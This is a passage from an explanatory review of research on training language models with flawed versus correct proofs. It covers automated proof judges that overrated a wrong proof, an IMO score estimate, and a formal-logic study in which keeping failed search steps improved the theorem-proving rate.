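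A proof can be wrong even when the model's judgements of it are unanimous. The complete system accepted 25 proofs in this test, and the outside graders gave 23 of them full marks. One of the other two received zero because it relied on an invalid claim of symmetry, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Each of the three versions of the model had given this proof full marks in all eight of its judgements. If the 24 judgements had been independent, such a mistake would have been very unlikely.

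At the 2026 IMO, the system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own judges had estimated about 32 because they overrated its proofs of two problems, which the official graders gave only one point each.

The recipe produced a very strong system with training data that included proofs nobody had filtered for correctness. It is unclear whether including them helped, because Moshkov and colleagues did not train another version on correct proofs alone, and the proofs made up a small part of a data set devoted mainly to judging.

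### Failed searches in formal proof

Formal proof avoids the problem of unreliable judges, because a program checks every step. In *Learn from Failure*, An, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this checking to study failed attempts. They generated theorems in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by "and", "or" and "implies", verified the proofs with the proof checker Lean, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on proofs of 109,887 theorems.

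Suppose a model has to prove that if $p$ is true, then "$p$ or $q$" is true. After assuming $p$, it could try to prove $q$, but this is impossible, so it has to go back and prove $p$ instead. An and colleagues kept full searches like this one in the training data, including the dead end, the instruction to go back, and the successful path. They tested the fine-tuned models on 1,000 theorems with longer proofs than those in the training data.

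| Training text | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Successful path only | 59.3% |
| Full search, but without training the student to write the failed steps | 75.6% |
| Full search | 88.7% |
| Full search, including longer searches | 72.4% |

The failed steps are less valuable than the gap between 59.3% and 88.7% suggests. The student trained only on successful paths had not learned to backtrack, so one wrong step could end its attempt. When An and colleagues had a search program try alternatives for it, this student proved up to 88.4% of the theorems, though it needed 72% more calls to Lean than the student trained on full searches.

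The second and third rows are a fairer comparison. Both students were given the failed steps in training and learned when to go back, but only one also learned to write the failed steps, and its success rate was 13 points higher. Training on longer failed searches made the student worse. An and colleagues suggest that too many failed paths lower the quality of the data, but longer searches may also have run into the limit of 1,500 words per attempt.

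However, the failed steps in this study were legal moves. Trying to prove $q$ is allowed even though it doesn't lead to the proof, and every training text ended in a complete, correct proof. The results support keeping abandoned approaches in proofs that eventually succeed, but they don't show that a student model can safely imitate invalid inferences.

### When complete, correct proofs seem necessary

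Training on correct proofs seems most important when imitation is the last stage of training and the student's proofs have to be valid. No later stage would then discourage the false steps the student has learned, and making them even slightly more often could invalidate many long proofs. This conclusion rests mostly on the calculation of how errors compound and on Qu and colleagues' comparison, which favors correct proofs but doesn't isolate the effect of correctness.

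Reinforcement learning can correct some bad habits, but Qu and colleagues and Moshkov and colleagues both left out problems on which every attempt failed. A model therefore has to write some good proofs at a given difficulty before reinforcement learning can help at that level. Verifiers also need correct proofs in their training data, because a verifier trained only on flawed proofs could get a perfect reward by rejecting everything.

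Flawed proofs can be used to train a model to judge and revise proofs, provided the labels are mostly right. Abandoned approaches also seem acceptable when a correct proof follows. It is less certain that flawed proofs suit an early stage of imitation, where the student learns how to lay out an argument. The Nemotron recipe included them at such a stage, but there was no version trained on correct proofs for comparison.

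A developer can't simply require correct proofs for problems that the teacher never proves. In the study of spliced hints, training on the teacher's successful proofs produced more high-scoring attempts, but only on problems the student could already solve. Human experts can supply some of the missing proofs, although the study that rewrote expert proofs for a student tested that student only on final answers.

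None of these studies compared a student trained on correct proofs with one trained on flawed proofs of the same problems, using one proof per problem and equal amounts of text, and then graded the validity of the proofs each student wrote. Such an experiment should test proofs with minor omissions separately from proofs with fatal errors, since a missing reason may do much less harm than a false lemma. Testing the students again after reinforcement learning would show whether any difference lasts. For problems that the teacher never proves, the experiment would have to compare including its flawed proofs with leaving those problems out.
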